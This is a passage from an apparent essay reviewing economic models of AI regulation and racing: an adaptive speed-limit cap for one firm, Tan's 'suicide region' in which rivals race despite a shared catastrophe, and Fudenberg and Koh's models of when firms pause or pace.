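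The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale the technology at each date. The cap is the level the regulator would choose if they controlled the technology and had only their own evidence, so it changes as they learn more. Below the cap, the firm chooses freely and pays no tax. Drug regulators do something similar when they allow trials on more patients after good early results.

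In the example above, the cap starts at zero because the regulator also puts the probability of danger at 60 percent. Suppose public inspectors then run a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous technologies and never fails a safe one. A pass lowers the probability of danger to 13 percent, so the regulator lifts the cap. Ignoring any loss from delay, society's expected gain is 0.16.

The paper's first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. The regulator judges each rule by its worst result across every way the firm might learn and every degree to which it might undervalue harm. The speed limit may not have the best average result, since a firm with a perfect private test would have to wait for the inspectors.

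A firm that goes more slowly than the cap allows does no harm. It undervalues the danger, so any evidence that makes it hold back would also persuade a regulator who saw it. If the firm in the example also has its own independent test, which catches 40 percent of dangerous technologies, it will sometimes stop after the regulator has lifted the cap. Society's expected gain then rises from 0.16 to 0.26. The same reasoning applies when a firm holds back because it expects useful news later.

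The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule with the best worst-case guarantee that a regulator would never later want to replace. When a firm stops below the cap, the regulator can infer that the firm has seen something worrying and has no reason to push it further. When a firm reaches the cap, the regulator keeps the cap because it can't tell whether the firm has strong evidence of safety or is only weakly optimistic. A bonus for reaching the cap could give an equally good worst-case guarantee, but it would pay firms to ignore bad news, and the regulator would later want to cancel it. The planners in Guillouet and Martimort's model needed a cap because they would otherwise abandon their own plan, whereas here the regulator already wants to keep to the plan and uses the cap to control the firm.

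These results hold only if the firm and society want the same thing and differ only in that the firm is more willing to take risks. A company that held back a safe technology to protect an older product would do harm by going slowly, and a cap could not prevent that. The model also has only two states, one where more scale always helps and one where it always hurts, so it does not cover a technology that is useful up to an unknown threshold and fatal beyond it. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that most results in their earlier paper extend to more than two states if the states can be ranked.

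The model also requires the harm to have a finite value, and it includes no event that ends the world. We could treat extinction as a very large loss, but the value we chose would then largely determine the cap. If the loss from danger is 4,000 instead of 4, the regulator should keep the cap at zero until the probability of danger falls below 0.025 percent. A regulator can learn from the theorems what kind of rule to use, but still has to estimate the danger and put a value on survival.

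### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

A speed limit applies to one firm. If several firms compete, each may fear that slowing down will simply let another get there first.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan models two rivals who can each deploy a very powerful AI. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and whoever deployed it wins a prize V. Otherwise both rivals suffer a loss D. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

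leading: πV − (1 − π)D − I

following: −(1 − π)D.

The expected catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player prefers to lead whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of being safe.

| Loss to each player from a catastrophe | A player races if the prize is above | Deploying has a positive expected payoff for the leader above | For both players together above |
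|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 1,122 | 2,233 |

Tan calls the gap between the second and third columns the "suicide region". In this region, each player races to deploy even though it expects to lose by deploying, because it expects to lose more if the other deploys first. A larger catastrophe widens the gap.

This is why a warning might not slow the race. If it convinces both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, D rises and the second column stays the same. A warning that the technology is more likely to fail has some effect, because it lowers the chance of winning anything. If the chance of safety drops from 90 to 50 percent, players race only for prizes above 20, up from 11, so they still race for a prize of 100.

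Fear of a rival's AI can even speed up the race. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and a company thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe but its rival's has only 85 percent. Deploying first then seems to reduce everyone's expected loss by 50, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the company would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Both companies can reason this way if each trusts its own safety work more than the other's.

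Tan suggests two remedies. One is a liability that falls only on the company that deploys an unsafe AI. To make its choice match what is best for both companies, the liability must be twice the loss D, or 2,000 when the loss is 1,000. Nobody could collect this after extinction, so companies would have to post the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate. Losing 200 for certain would deter a company as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 2,000. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the same example, the loser of the race would have to receive about 48 percent of it.

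Even the smaller forfeit depends on reliable safety certificates, so Westover's objection to safety assessments applies here too.

### When danger does slow the race

Koh and the game theorist Drew Fudenberg find in two papers that greater danger can make firms stop sooner or go more slowly. Both papers assume that the firms know the hazard.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each develop a technology at a steady speed until they stop for good. A disaster ends both firms' profits. Its hazard depends on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped, so it is a step hazard.

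Suppose that a year of a firm's own progress raises its profit by 10 percent, a year of its rival's progress lowers it by 8 percent, and the hazard rises as the technology advances. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop when the hazard reaches 10 percent a year. At that point, a firm whose rival had stopped would gain 10 percent from another year of progress but run a 10 percent risk of losing everything, so it would stop too, and its rival knows this. Below 10 percent, the rival would keep going, so a firm that stopped would only fall behind.

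If the firms could agree to stop together, they would stop at a hazard of 2 percent, because joint progress raises each firm's profit by only 2 percent a year. Competition therefore makes them accept a hazard five times as high, though they would still stop if it were high enough.

Lack of trust does more damage. Suppose the hazard is already 12 percent a year, firms discount profits at 5 percent, and a firm takes six months on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks there is less than a 19 percent chance that the other would ever be willing to stop, both race until disaster. If firms could notice instantly, this threshold would fall only to 17 percent. If each firm instead puts the chance at 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop have at most a 5 percent chance of racing forever.

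The result can reverse if the danger continues after the firms stop. Suppose each year of progress permanently adds one percentage point to the hazard. With the same profits and discount rate, firms stop if the existing hazard is above zero but below 5 percent a year. They keep going if it is higher, because they then have less expected future profit to protect.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), pausing can end such a state hazard because safety research continues. AI is harmless as long as the most advanced system stays within a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. Beyond the threshold, AI poses a known hazard. Firms can race at full speed, pause, or pace themselves by moving exactly as fast as the threshold.

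Suppose the threshold rises at half the firms' full speed and the hazard beyond it is constant. With the profits above, the two firms' profits grow by 2 percent a year if both race and by 1 percent if both pace. Both firms are therefore better off racing if the hazard is below 1 percent a year and pacing if it is above that.

Firms may still race at hazards where both would prefer to pace. A leader that slows down against a rival that never does gives up half of its 10 percent growth, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 5 percent. At hazards between 1 and 5 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning neither firm would change its strategy alone.

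Pacing also becomes harder if firms can hide systems they have built but not yet deployed, because a firm that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival responds.

| Yearly hazard beyond the threshold | If progress is public | Longest delay in seeing a rival's progress that still allows pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Racing | Pacing never lasts |
| 1.1% | Racing or pacing | 7.5 months |
| 2% | Racing or pacing | 6.5 years |
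| 6% | Pacing | No limit |

A delay of a few months matters only when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Faster safety research also helps. If the threshold rises at 80 percent of full speed, the two cut-offs fall from 1 to 0.4 percent and from 5 to 2 percent.

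### Why the models disagree

In Tan's model, a player that holds back expects its rival to deploy anyway, with the same risk of catastrophe. Holding back wouldn't reduce that risk, so the risk doesn't affect the player's choice. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival can see a firm slow down and may have reason to do the same.

In Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence, the catastrophe no longer cancels out if neither side strikes as long as both wait. With a loss of 1,000 and the numbers above, a player would then need a prize above 122, instead of 11, before moving first.

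The size of the prize also matters. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, including military dominance, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that falls behind still earns something and can catch up. Tan's model better fits a government that expects to lose its independence if it comes second, and Fudenberg and Koh's better fits a company that expects to lose market share.

AI companies' statements fit the more hopeful model better. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, so they are weak evidence of what either company would do.

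### If the firms don't know the hazard

Uncertainty makes racing more attractive for the same reason it made running the technology more attractive to a single planner. If the hazard beyond the threshold in the pacing example is instead 10 percent a year with probability 10 percent, and zero otherwise, the expected hazard is 1 percent. Racing and pacing would be equally good if the hazard were known to be 1 percent. But two firms with this uncertainty value racing as if the hazard were only 0.25 percent, so they can't sustain permanent pacing. They would prefer to pace together only if they put the probability of danger above about 32 percent.

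A race can also strengthen the firms' reasons for continuing it. Suppose they put the probability of danger at 40 percent. Both would prefer to pace, but neither trusts the other, so they race. If they survive for a little over three years without a warning, their estimate falls to 32 percent, and they no longer want to return to pacing.

If the companies hold different beliefs, the more optimistic one determines how fast the technology advances. A worried company that slows down alone doesn't make itself safer, because the hazard depends on whichever company is ahead. It would do better to share its evidence, since a convinced rival would also want to slow down. But the rival may suspect a trick, especially if the evidence comes from private tests. With a cap on both companies, neither has to trust the other's evidence, but a regulator has to be able to see how far each has got.

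A clear public warning can end the race in this example because it proves that the hazard is 10 percent a year, above the 5 percent at which racing stops being an equilibrium. Tan's conclusion about warnings therefore depends on assuming that rivals will not respond to restraint.

The warning must also come early enough for the firms to prefer a pause. The longer they race, the further their systems move beyond the safety threshold, and the longer a pause must last for safety research to catch up. The hazard continues throughout that pause. After about 19 years of racing, safety research would need another 19 years to catch up, and the firms would rather keep racing even though they now know the technology is dangerous.
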